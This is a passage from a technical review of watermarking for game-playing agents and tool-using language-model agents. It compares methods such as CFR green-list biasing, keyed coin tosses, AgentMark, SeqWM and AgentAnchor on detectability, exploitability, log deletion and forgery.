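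where |I| is the number of decision points in the game. The first term is the ordinary error from stopping the training early, and it shrinks towards zero as T grows. The second term limits the cost of the mark. As in chess, the adjustments favour a green move over a red one by δ/(1 − γ), which is the most the mark can add to the average regret at one decision point.

The limit is very loose, because the proof adds up this maximum over every decision point in the game. A player who bets can't also reach the decision points that follow a check, and at many points all the moves have the same colour. In a game with a million decision points and payoffs between −1 and 1, δ = 0.00001 and γ = 0.25 give a limit of about 13, which is more than a player could lose, so the actual loss has to be measured.

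### Goofspiel and Battleship

Kim and Sandholm tested the mark on two games with tens of millions of possible histories each. In their version of Goofspiel, players use seven cards each to bid secretly for prizes. In their small version of Battleship, each player hides two ships on a 3-by-2 board and fires three shots. Kim and Sandholm trained strategies for 2,000 rounds with three algorithms: counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) and two faster versions, CFR+ and DCFR. They set γ to 0.25 and δ to 0.00001, scaled up to match the size of each game's payoffs.

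| Game and algorithm | Exploitability, unmarked | Exploitability, marked | Actions to reach z = 4 | AUC per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, CFR | 0.0503 | 0.0516 | 55 | 0.917 |
| Goofspiel, CFR+ | 0.00036 | 0.00153 | 86 | 0.929 |
| Goofspiel, DCFR | 0.00393 | 0.00390 | 112 | 0.937 |
| Battleship, CFR | 0.0830 | 0.1050 | 277 | 0.868 |
| Battleship, CFR+ | 0.00156 | 0.00447 | 92 | 0.982 |
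| Battleship, DCFR | 0.00707 | 0.00845 | 63 | 0.985 |

The watermark roughly quadrupled the exploitability of CFR+ in Goofspiel and tripled it in Battleship, but exploitability was very low to begin with. In both games, CFR+ with the watermark was still harder to exploit than DCFR without it, so the choice of algorithm affected exploitability more than the watermark did.

At 30 seconds a move for each player, 100 actions take less than two hours. But the number of actions needed to reach z = 4 depends a lot on luck. In Goofspiel, marked CFR reached it in half as many actions as marked DCFR, yet both had a z-score of 12 after 1,000 actions.

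The evidence is also uneven, as it was in chess. Marked CFR+ had a z-score of 13 after 1,000 actions of Goofspiel, which implies an average z-score of about 4.1 for each batch of 100 actions. If every batch had similar evidence, the AUC would be about 0.998 instead of 0.929. One likely reason is that a recurring choice has the same colour each time. An investigator should therefore compare the true key with random keys before relying on the z-score.

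Kim and Sandholm also varied δ for CFR+:

| δ | Exploitability, Goofspiel | Actions to z = 4, Goofspiel | Exploitability, Battleship | Actions to z = 4, Battleship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.716 | 29 | 3.72 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.152 | 15 | 2.13 | 15 |
| 0.001 | 0.0175 | 70 | 0.397 | 16 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00153 | 86 | 0.00447 | 92 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.00137 | 112 | 0.00194 | 136 |

A chess-style match between the marked and unmarked strategies would not have revealed the damage shown at the top of this table. With δ = 0.1, the marked Goofspiel strategy averaged +0.005 a game against the unmarked one, slightly better than breaking even. But the unmarked strategy does not adapt to exploit its opponent, and an opponent who did could have gained about 0.7 a game against the marked strategy.

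At the bottom of the table, making δ a thousand times smaller hardly weakened the watermark. A bonus of 0.00000001 is too small to outweigh any payoff difference that matters, so it probably works as a tie-breaker, as the smallest bonus did in chess.

The training method may create many such near-ties. Before the program updates its regrets, it multiplies each payoff by the probability that chance and the opponent's moves lead to that decision point, but it doesn't scale down the bonus in the same way. If an opponent allows a situation only once in a million rounds, a payoff difference of 1 counts as 0.000001, and a bonus of 0.00001 outweighs it. Good players would rarely reach some of the starting situations in Kim and Sandholm's test games, so the mark may take longer to detect in ordinary play between strong players.

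### A lean in matching pennies

Matching pennies shows the trade-off between payoff and detection in its simplest form. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match, and loses 1 if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose a developer marks an agent by making it show heads 55% of the time, a lean of 0.05. An opponent who knows this can choose the same reply every round, winning 55% of rounds and losing 45%, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. Each round provides an average of 0.55 ln(1.1) + 0.45 ln(0.9) = 0.0050 of evidence, measured by the divergence used earlier for agents that mix. At the error rate for z = 4, the investigator needs 10.36 / 0.0050, or about 2,070 rounds.

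| Lean towards heads | Opponent's gain per round | Rounds to detect | Opponent's total gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 510 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2,070 | 210 |
| 0.025 | 0.05 | 8,290 | 410 |

Halving the watermark's lean halves the loss per round but quadruples the time needed to detect it. If an opponent exploits the lean from the start, the total loss before detection therefore doubles.

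Kim and Sandholm's training method would not reliably produce even this lean. Suppose heads is green and tails is red for the player who wants the coins to match, with δ = 0.15 and γ = 0.25. Heads gets a bonus of 0.15 and tails a penalty of 0.05. During training, the opponent learns to show heads only 45% of the time. For the marked player, heads is then worth −0.10 + 0.15 = 0.05 and tails is worth 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05, so the bonus gives that player no reason to favour heads.

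The marked player's mix of moves has to keep the opponent indifferent between their own moves, so it depends on the colours of the opponent's moves. Those colours are unrelated to the player's green list, so the surplus of green moves averages zero over many random keys. The method needs games where a player can favour one move over another without disturbing the equilibrium. Its success in Goofspiel and Battleship suggests that these games leave plenty of room to do so.

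### Keyed coin tosses

A developer can watermark a matching-pennies player without biasing it toward heads or tails by using a secret key to generate every choice. Each round, the agent feeds the key and a counter into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The agent shows heads if the output is 0 and tails if it is 1, then increases the counter by one.

Heads still comes up about half the time, and an opponent without the key gains nothing because they can't predict the next toss. An investigator with the key can predict every toss. A player whose tosses are unrelated to the key matches each prediction with probability ½, so the chance of 15 matches in a row is 1 in 32,768, slightly below the error rate for z = 4. Detection therefore takes 15 rounds instead of 2,070. If a cheat takes only one toss in five from the agent, 60% of the tosses will match,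 and the investigator will need about 510 rounds.

This argument follows from the rules of the game and hasn't come from a published experiment. It depends on three conditions.

The key must stay secret, because an opponent who obtains it can win every round. That opponent gains 1 per round, compared with 0.1 for someone who learns only about the 0.05 lean. The investigator also holds the key and could misuse it.

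*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) avoids sharing the secret key by using a digital signature, which only the key's owner can produce but anyone can check. The model signs one part of its text and encodes the signature in a later part. A coin-tossing agent could make some truly random tosses, sign the results and encode the signature as heads and tails in later tosses. But signatures are typically hundreds of bits long, so encoding one would take hundreds of rounds. An opponent could also predict the last few tosses by testing every possible ending until one produced a valid signature.

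The counter must never repeat a value. If the agent resets it at the start of each match, an opponent who recorded the first match can win every round of the second. Using the position in place of a counter, as the chess watermark does, would be even worse, because every round of matching pennies presents the same position and the agent would always show the same side of the coin.

Finally, the investigator must be able to recover the counter. A playing site could use its public match number and the round number as the counter. If some of the record is missing and the investigator has to try 1,000 possible starting points, they need about 25 matching tosses instead of 15 to keep the same error rate.

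*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) solves this problem without a public match number. Its program generates the first part of each text with true randomness and, once that part contains enough randomness, uses it as a unique label for the rest. The detector tries each possible beginning of the text as the label. An agent could do the same with its first 64 or so tosses, but the mark would start later.

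Keyed tosses identify an agent's output but not its strategy. If a rival copies the agent's probabilities but uses different random numbers, its moves won't carry the mark. A program trained on the agent's recorded games will also learn to show heads half the time without reproducing the mark. A developer worried about theft may therefore prefer to build a bias into the strategy, even if it weakens play.

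### Distribution-preserving sampling

The same idea works with any probabilities. In distribution-preserving sampling, an agent uses keyed numbers instead of ordinary random ones but still makes each move as often as its strategy requires. Suppose a poker agent should bet 60% of the time and check 40%. The key and counter produce a number u between 0 and 1, and the agent bets if u is at most 0.6. Someone with the key and a reference copy of the agent can reproduce every choice, as in the replay tests for language models.

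Christ and colleagues' test doesn't even need the reference copy. Applied to this agent, it gives each bet a score of ln(1/u) and each check a score of ln(1/(1 − u)). If u is 0.1, the agent bets and scores 2.30, while an unrelated player who checks scores only 0.11. An unrelated player averages exactly 1, whatever their strategy. The marked agent averages 1 plus the entropy of its choice, a measure of how unpredictable the choice is:

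H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

The table shows why the method needs an agent that randomises. The last column is for an investigator who knows the agent's probabilities and wants to rule out a player who uses the same probabilities with different random numbers.

| Agent's probabilities for two moves | Average score with the key | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.69 | 15 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.67 | 16 |
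| 90% and 10% | 1.33 | 32 |
| 99% and 1% | 1.06 | 185 |
| 100% and 0% | 1.00 | No number is enough |

The test is weaker if it ignores the probabilities. Using the score alone, it needs roughly 65 decisions from the 60/40 agent, according to a standard bound on sums of such scores. If an agent always plays its best move, as a chess engine does, the key has no choice to influence.

For choices with more than two options, *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) uses a rule it credits to Aaronson. The key gives each option i a number ξᵢ between 0 and 1, and the program picks the option with the smallest value of −ln(ξᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the option's probability. Suppose three moves have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the key gives them 0.40, 0.70 and 0.60. The values are 1.83, 1.19 and 2.55, so the agent makes the second move. Over many keys, each move is still chosen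 with its original probability, but the chosen moves tend to have high numbers, which an investigator can check using the key.

The draws can also carry a message, such as a customer's identity. *PIVOT* (2026) arranges a language model's options along a line in a secret order, gives each a length equal to its probability, and reverses the order to switch a message bit from 0 to 1. Chen and Gündüz (2026), in *Embedding Information in Policy Randomness*, prove that an agent can embed a message without changing the probability of any action, and that someone who shares the random numbers can still read it. In their simulations, a receiver who saw only the effects of the agent's actions could recover nearly all messages after about 40 to 50 steps. Accuracy was generally higher for more random strategies. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, apply distribution-preserving sampling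 to agents that use tools.

In a game, keeping the right probability at each step isn't enough, because an opponent can exploit a pattern across steps. An agent that tosses a fair coin once and then alternates between heads and tails has an even chance of heads in every round, but an opponent can predict every choice after the first. *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking* (Amir, Flageat and Prorok, 2025) uses such a pattern as the watermark. It replaces the independent noise in a robot's movements with noise concentrated in a secret band of frequencies, which an observer can detect in video footage. Each movement keeps its original distribution, but successive movements become related. This may be harmless for a robot that has no opponent, but a rival in matching pennies could learn the pattern without the key.

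Christ and colleagues set a stricter standard. Without the key, no efficient test should distinguish the marked program from the original, even if the tester chooses the inputs and sees many outputs. Any method of predicting the agent's moves better than chance would be such a test, so an agent that meets this standard is safe from opponents with realistic computing power.

### Can a short key last through a long game?

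A truly random player of matching pennies uses one random bit per round, while a keyed player may use a single 128-bit key for thousands of rounds. *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) proves that an opponent with unlimited computing power can exploit this shortage of random bits. If the player has random bits for only 90% of the rounds, the opponent can win at least 0.1 a round on average.

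The opponent lists every possible key, works out the next move each would produce, and bets on the majority prediction. After each toss, they cross out the keys whose predictions were wrong. Every lost round eliminates at least half of the remaining keys, so with a 128-bit key the opponent loses at most 128 rounds. In a game of 1,000 rounds, the opponent would win at least 0.87 a round on average.

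No real opponent can list 2¹²⁸ keys. For players with realistic limits on computing time, Budinich and Fortnow prove that short keys are enough for a near-equilibrium if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, although modern encryption depends on them. An ordinary poker program that stretches a short random seed into a long series of draws relies on the same assumption, so keying the draws adds no new mathematical weakness, though it does add the risk that more people may have the key.

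*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extends the need for fresh randomness to repeated two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and equilibrium requires mixing. For players with unlimited computing power, the randomness required grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Other games can require very little randomness. In one of the paper's examples, both players earn 3 a round by cooperating, and each threatens to punish the other for deviating. They can cooperate predictably until the last round and toss a coin only then. A keyed mark in that equilibrium would provide one coin toss of evidence per match, so confirming it would take about 15 complete matches, however long each one was.

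### Could a lean be free?

Kim and Sandholm leave open whether a developer can train a lean into a strategy without making it more exploitable. They suggest multiplying the bonuses and penalties by a constant below 1 after every round of training. If the constant is 0.9, the total effect at one decision point is at most nine times the initial gap between bonus and penalty, however long the training lasts. The average effect per round therefore falls toward zero, and the strategy still approaches an equilibrium.

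But nobody knows whether this would lead to an equilibrium with extra green moves. A game can have many equilibria, and which one CFR approaches is an open question. The early bonuses might steer the program towards one with more green moves, or their effect might fade as the bonuses do.

The game must also have an equilibrium that can carry the watermark. Kim and Sandholm note that even small poker games such as Kuhn poker have many equilibria. In Kuhn poker, the first player can bluff with the lowest card at any rate from zero to one-third, provided they bet the highest card three times as often and adjust their calls to match. A developer could use the key to set the bluffing rate without making the player exploitable. Matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so an opponent can exploit any fixed preference for heads or tails.

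## Do watermark tests work on language-model agents that use tools?

The rules of poker define a player's legal moves, but no rules define the moves of an agent that books flights or edits files. A developer who wants to watermark this kind of agent must first decide what counts as a move. AgentMark, designed by Huang and colleagues, separates what the agent does next, such as searching for a flight, from how it does it, such as the dates it enters. It treats the choice of what to do next as the move. Other designs use the tool call, a structured request that the agent sends to another program.

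A key can favour some options over others only if the agent has a list of options at each decision point, and the investigator needs the same list to work out which options the key favoured. The test environment ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, lists every permitted action, and ToolBench, a collection of requests that agents answer by calling online services, lists the available tools. A search box accepts any text, so it has no such list. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated online shop, where the model wrote its search queries without the key, so those steps carried no watermark.

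Most designs also need a probability for each option. AgentMark gets these probabilities by prompting the model for them, so it works with models that a developer can only reach through a commercial service. When Huang and colleagues repeated tasks, the probabilities were similar at the first step but differed more at later steps as the runs diverged. The action log therefore has to record the probabilities, because an investigator can't reliably recreate them afterwards.

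### When the log contains only actions

A watermark in the agent's text is often useless for identifying the agent because the investigator doesn't see the text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Protecting Agentic Systems' Intellectual Property via Watermarking*, surveyed 29 commercial agent platforms and found that 24 showed customers the agent's actions and final answer but hid its reasoning. A model might write a sentence about bookmarking a travel post, while the log records only "bookmark".

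The text of a tool call is also a poor place for a watermark. It's short, and it has to follow a strict format, so changing a word can break it. A bias towards certain tokens mostly affects how the model writes the call and has little effect on which tool it picks.

A text watermark can still work if the text is preserved. Huang and colleagues combined AgentMark with SynthID-Text, and the SynthID-Text test still detected its watermark in 96.6% of cases on ToolBench. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) also uses wording, varying how the agent expresses a decision while keeping the tool and its inputs the same. The investigator therefore needs a record of the wording.

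### Biased choices and keyed draws

*Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the green-list method most directly. The key and the round number select a set of favoured behaviours. The program multiplies each favoured behaviour's probability by at least 1.5, rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1, and draws a behaviour. For example, if an agent would bookmark a post 40% of the time, tag it 30% and like it 30%, favouring only bookmarks with a multiplier of 1.5 raises their share to 50% after rescaling.

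The test counts favoured behaviours and calculates a z-score, as in chess. In a simulated social network, agents with six different personalities each completed two runs of 50 rounds. Three of the six available behaviours were favoured, so an unmarked agent should make about 25 favoured choices per run. The marked agents made 39 to 42, which gives z-scores of about 4.0 to 4.8. The minimum boost would produce only about 30 if the agent otherwise chose favoured behaviours half the time. The actual boost must have been much larger, and it changed the agents' behaviour considerably.

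The unmarked agents' 12 scores all fell between 0 and 1.4, although nearly half should have been negative if the runs were independent. Every run used the same key and so the same 50 favoured sets. If those sets happened to suit the agents' habits, all the scores would have risen together.

AgentMark avoids biasing the agent by using distribution-preserving sampling, in which the key controls the random draw but leaves the probabilities alone. Huang and colleagues give the example of an agent that is helping someone buy a ticket. It states probabilities of 40% for searching, 25% for booking, 15% for paying, 12% for checking in and 8% for modifying the booking. AgentMark rearranges these into groups of equally likely options:

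| Group | Chance of using this group | Chance of each option within it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 15% | 100% |
| Search, book | 20% | 50% |
| Search, book, pay | 9% | 33% |
| Search, book, pay, check in | 16% | 25% |
| All five | 40% | 20% |

The total chance of searching is 15% + 10% + 3% + 4% + 8% = 40%, as the agent stated. The key determines the group, and a hidden message determines the option within it. A group of two options carries one bit of the message, a group of five carries two or three, and a group of one carries none.

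The message is an identifier, such as a customer number. Each hidden bit records whether a set of the identifier's bits, chosen with a key, contains an odd or even number of ones. An investigator who recovers enough hidden bits can solve for the identifier, no matter which steps are missing from the log. Hidden bits read from an unrelated log will usually contradict each other. If the investigator has k more hidden bits than the identifier has bits, the chance that those from an unrelated log are consistent is about 1 in 2ᵏ. In simulations, 0.4% of unmarked logs passed this consistency test with eight extra bits, and none of 1,000 passed with 14.

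Huang and colleagues tested AgentMark on the commercial model DeepSeek-Chat and compared it with a biased watermark similar to Agent Guide. The table shows the share of tasks the agents completed.

| Tasks | No watermark | AgentMark | Biased watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, standard test | 89.5% | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| ALFWorld, different mix of tasks | 96.8% | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| ToolBench | 59.9% | 59.7% | 58.5% |

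AgentMark had almost no effect on the success rate, while the biased watermark lowered it by more than ten percentage points on the standard household tasks. With a second commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate under AgentMark stayed within three points of the unmarked agent's.

AgentMark carried an average of 25.5 bits per task on the standard ALFWorld test and 4.9 on ToolBench. An investigator needs 23 bits to recover an 8-bit identifier at about the error rate of z = 4, because 15 extra bits are needed beyond the identifier itself. Collecting them takes about one ALFWorld task or five ToolBench tasks.

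An and colleagues compared AgentMark with their own design, SeqWM, on a test that only checks whether a watermark is present. AgentMark's z-scores ranged from −2.0 to 1.3. An and colleagues acknowledge that AgentMark isn't meant to be evaluated this way, so the low scores don't show that its identifier was unreadable.

### Keying choices to recent actions

SeqWM links each choice to the three actions before it. The program combines the key with those actions to draw eight favoured sets, each containing two or three of the available options. An option gets a larger boost if it appears in more of the sets. If the agent's original probability for option b is P(b), and b appears in s(b) of m sets, the new probability is

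P′(b) = P(b) exp(δ s(b) / m) / Z

Here δ is the strength of the watermark, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An and colleagues used m = 8 and δ = 2.

Suppose an agent can use a search tool, a calendar or an email program, and each set contains two of the three:

| Tool | Original probability | Sets containing it | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50% | 4 of 8 | 2.72 | 36% |
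| Calendar | 30% | 7 of 8 | 5.75 | 46% |
| Email | 20% | 5 of 8 | 3.49 | 18% |

A different series of actions would change the sets, which might then favour the search tool instead. How often the agent uses each tool overall may therefore change little, even though its choices after any particular series of actions change.

To test a log, the investigator looks at every run of four consecutive actions. They use the first three to rebuild the eight sets and count how many contain the fourth. They then compare the total with the totals for 1,000 wrong keys.

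An and colleagues tested SeqWM on ToolBench, ALFWorld and OASIS, a simulated social network, with three small open models. The unmarked agents' z-scores ranged from −0.93 to 0.21. The marked agents had these z-scores:

| Model | ToolBench | ALFWorld | OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 7.77 | 9.45 | 4.67 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.22 | 10.18 | 5.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.48 | 11.44 | 2.53 |

In eight of the nine cases, the true key scored higher than all 1,000 wrong keys. In the ninth, Qwen on OASIS, about nine wrong keys scored at least as high as the true key. A comparison with only 1,000 wrong keys can't establish that the probability of a false match is below about 1 in 1,000, even when the z-score is 11.

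These scores also cover more than one task. An and colleagues' formula for the expected surplus implies that the ToolBench total came from at least 386 decisions and the ALFWorld total from at least 697. A ToolBench task in their experiment lasts at most six steps, so the ToolBench result pools dozens of tasks and doesn't show that an investigator could identify the agent from one.

An and colleagues say SeqWM preserves the agent's usefulness, but they report no success rates, so its effect on performance is unclear. Their settings also raise every option's probability to at least 0.2 before applying the boost, a step the formula leaves out. This makes no difference in the example with three tools. But if an agent has ten tools, is 90% sure which one to use, and splits the other 10% evenly among the rest, the weights become 0.9 for the best tool and 0.2 for each of the other nine. The agent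 then picks the best tool only a third of the time, even before the watermark is applied. This may explain some of SeqWM's high scores, since a watermark can influence an agent's choices more when they are more random.

The reason for using eight sets is also uncertain. In An and colleagues' experiments on OASIS, a version with one set scored close to what would be expected without a watermark, even at higher strength. But their approximation predicts that at the same strength, one set should produce a z-score almost three times as high as eight sets, because averaging over eight sets makes the boosts more alike. The two versions may have differed in some other way.

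### Missing and reworded log entries

Logs are often incomplete, and someone who wants to hide an agent's origin may delete entries. If the favoured sets depend on the step number, a single deletion can shift every later action onto the wrong set. If five entries are missing from a log of 100 actions, on average only about 16 actions come before the first gap and keep their correct sets. With SeqWM, each missing action affects at most four of the runs the investigator checks, so five deletions affect at most 20 of the 97 runs.

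When An and colleagues deleted actions at random, Agent Guide's detection rate collapsed after a few deletions, while SeqWM's stayed nearly perfect at low deletion rates and then fell gradually. SeqWM still needs unbroken runs of four actions. If each action has a 10% chance of being missing, about 66% of the original four-action runs remain intact. That falls to 24% at a 30% chance and 6% at a 50% chance.

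Deleting steps reduces detection more in short logs. Rahaman and colleagues tested several keying methods on the same 50 ALFWorld logs, each covering one task, after deleting 30% of the steps. With keys based on the last three actions, as in SeqWM, they detected the watermark in only 2 of the 50 logs. With keys based on step numbers, they detected it in 43, because the remaining entries kept their original numbers. Agent Guide's weakness therefore depends on the log format, since an investigator can no longer match the step-number keys if someone renumbers the entries.

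AgentMark's keys depend partly on what the agent observed, so rewording the log can break them. Huang and colleagues had a language model reword the observations without changing their meaning, then recovered only about 17% of the hidden bits. Rahaman and colleagues reduce this problem by sorting observations into four broad categories and using the category in the key. About 91% of their keys survived moderate rewording.

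### Watermarks that pass to a copied model

Agent Guide, AgentMark and SeqWM all work through software outside the model. A thief who obtains the model itself can run it without that software, just as a thief with a chess engine's source code can remove its watermark. A thief can also train a new model on logs of the agent's behaviour. Wang and colleagues designed AgentWM to detect this kind of copying.

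AgentWM uses groups of tool sequences that achieve the same result. For example, an agent can move a file with one command, or copy it and then delete the original. The system gives each customer a secret selection of 5 to 20 groups and favours one version within each. If two versions were equally common before watermarking and the watermark strength is 2, the favoured one appears about 88% of the time. A model trained on that customer's logs should learn to favour the same versions.

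Unlike the other designs, AgentWM makes the change after the agent has acted, by replacing tool sequences in the log that the customer receives. The log can then list tools that the agent never called, which is a serious drawback if the customer uses the log for billing or for investigating an accident. Some substitutions may also matter in practice, since sending an email through Outlook instead of Gmail could mean sending it from a different account.

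To test a suspect model, the developer gives it private tasks and compares its preferences with the watermark's. Wang and colleagues trained 36 models on marked logs and 36 on clean ones, and with suitable thresholds their test separated the two groups almost perfectly. Even if the test made no errors on the 36 clean models, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 8%. Wang and colleagues also identified which customer's logs a thief had used, out of about 50,000 customers, 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the type of task.

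Two other designs also use choices that make little difference to the task. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) is for systems that divide work among several agents, and puts the watermark in the choice between agents that could do a job about equally well. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, 2026) protects collections of training logs by adding extra actions to them. A model trained on these logs reproduces the actions when given a secret phrase. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, this method had an average AUC of 0.943.

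### Can someone forge an agent's watermark?

An agent's owner may face a false accusation if someone else can imitate the watermark. If the key favours the same actions whenever a situation recurs, a shop or platform that handles many of the agent's logs may learn enough of these preferences to fake a log that passes the test, without learning the key.

Comparing the true key with wrong keys doesn't prevent a watermark test from attributing moves to the wrong agent. A forgery based on marked logs depends on the true key, and so do the moves of an honest chess player who has memorised a marked engine's advice.

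Rahaman and colleagues measured the risk of forgery by simulating forgers who had seen 200 marked ALFWorld logs. The forgers tried to fake 50 logs under each of four keying methods, and the test used a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. A log counted as "detected" if the test found evidence of the owner's watermark, and as "attributed" if the test also picked out the owner's identifier from 256 possibilities.

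| What the key depends on | Genuine logs detected | Forgeries detected | Forgeries attributed to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions | 48 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Recent actions | 47 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Recent observations | 45 of 50 | 41 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Recent observations and a fresh session identifier | 44 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The first two methods resemble the keys in AgentMark and SeqWM, but Rahaman and colleagues didn't test those systems, which choose actions and read the watermark differently from the ones tested. The simulated forgers were also unusually well informed, because the logs they had studied included versions of the same tasks. The experiment shows that recurring keys can leak, but it doesn't measure how often real forgers would succeed.

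The last row shows AgentAnchor, Rahaman and colleagues' own design. Each run of the agent gets a new public identifier, which the program combines with the secret key. The favoured actions in a given situation therefore change from session to session, so what an observer learns from old logs doesn't help with a new one. The identifier serves the same purpose as the counter in the keyed coin tosses and, like the counter, must never repeat. When the forgers could reuse sessions they had already observed, the test detected 44 of their 50 forgeries and attributed 25 to the owner.

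The test identifies an owner only if the evidence passes the 1 in 1,000 threshold and singles out one identifier. If the evidence supports an owner the investigator named in advance but doesn't rule out the others, the test reports only that. Otherwise it gives no verdict. On single marked logs, it identified the right owner in 42 of 50 ALFWorld tasks and 13 of 30 shopping tasks, and never identified a wrong one. When Rahaman and colleagues pooled logs in groups of five, it identified the right owner for all 16 groups. Editing the logs caused eight wrong attributions in 2,970 decisions on single logs.

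AgentAnchor depends on several assumptions:

- The secret key must stay secret, and everyone who holds it must be honest, since they could forge a log for any owner.
- Someone trustworthy must issue the session identifiers and keep a record of them.
- The log must report the agent's probabilities accurately, because the test uses them to calculate how strong the evidence is.

The party that holds the log may have a reason to alter it. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes resellers who rebrand a developer's agent or replace it with a cheaper model. Because the reseller stores the log to measure customers' usage, *TRACE* assumes that the reseller can read and change all of the evidence. In Rahaman and colleagues' tests, removing or replacing the session identifier reduced detection to zero. A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that the agent came from somewhere else.

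A positive result shows only that the log contains steps from the owner's agent. Someone could have altered other steps afterwards. If the owner is accused of a harmful purchase, showing that the purchase was in the original log would still take separate evidence, such as a digital signature on each entry.

*LoRo-Mark* (2026) adds a watermark only when the agent receives a request with a valid cryptographic code. Ordinary runs are unmarked, so observers can't learn the watermark from their logs, and investigators can't use it to trace those logs. To test a suspected agent, an investigator has to send it such a request while it's still running.

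### Larger models, mixed logs and further training

The main experiments used models with nine billion parameters or fewer, except for AgentMark's tests on DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none used a current leading model. A stronger model may put more of its probability on a single tool, which would leave less room for a watermark, much like a forced move in chess. AgentAnchor also needs direct access to the model's token probabilities.

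The strength of the watermark matters more in long tasks, because an early mistake can affect everything that follows. AgentAnchor limits the change at each step but still allows a large one. If two halves of the options each have a 50% chance, the watermark can raise the favoured half's chance to about 91%. Rahaman and colleagues do not claim that the marked agent performs as well as the original.

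The experiments also don't cover long logs that mix actions from several agents or from an agent and a person. This could be a particular problem for SeqWM. Suppose a marked agent and an unmarked one each contribute half of the actions in random order, and the investigator can't tell whose actions are whose. Only about one in 16 runs of four consecutive actions would come entirely from the marked agent. The surplus would fall to about a sixteenth of its usual size, and the investigator would need roughly 256 times as many decisions to reach the same z-score. The loss would be much smaller if the agents took turns in long blocks.

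Wang and colleagues showed that a model can pick up AgentWM's preferences from marked logs, but they didn't test whether the preferences remain if the thief then trains the model further on clean logs. They also built copies from a different base model than the original agent's and reported how well those copies performed, but not whether the watermark test detected them.
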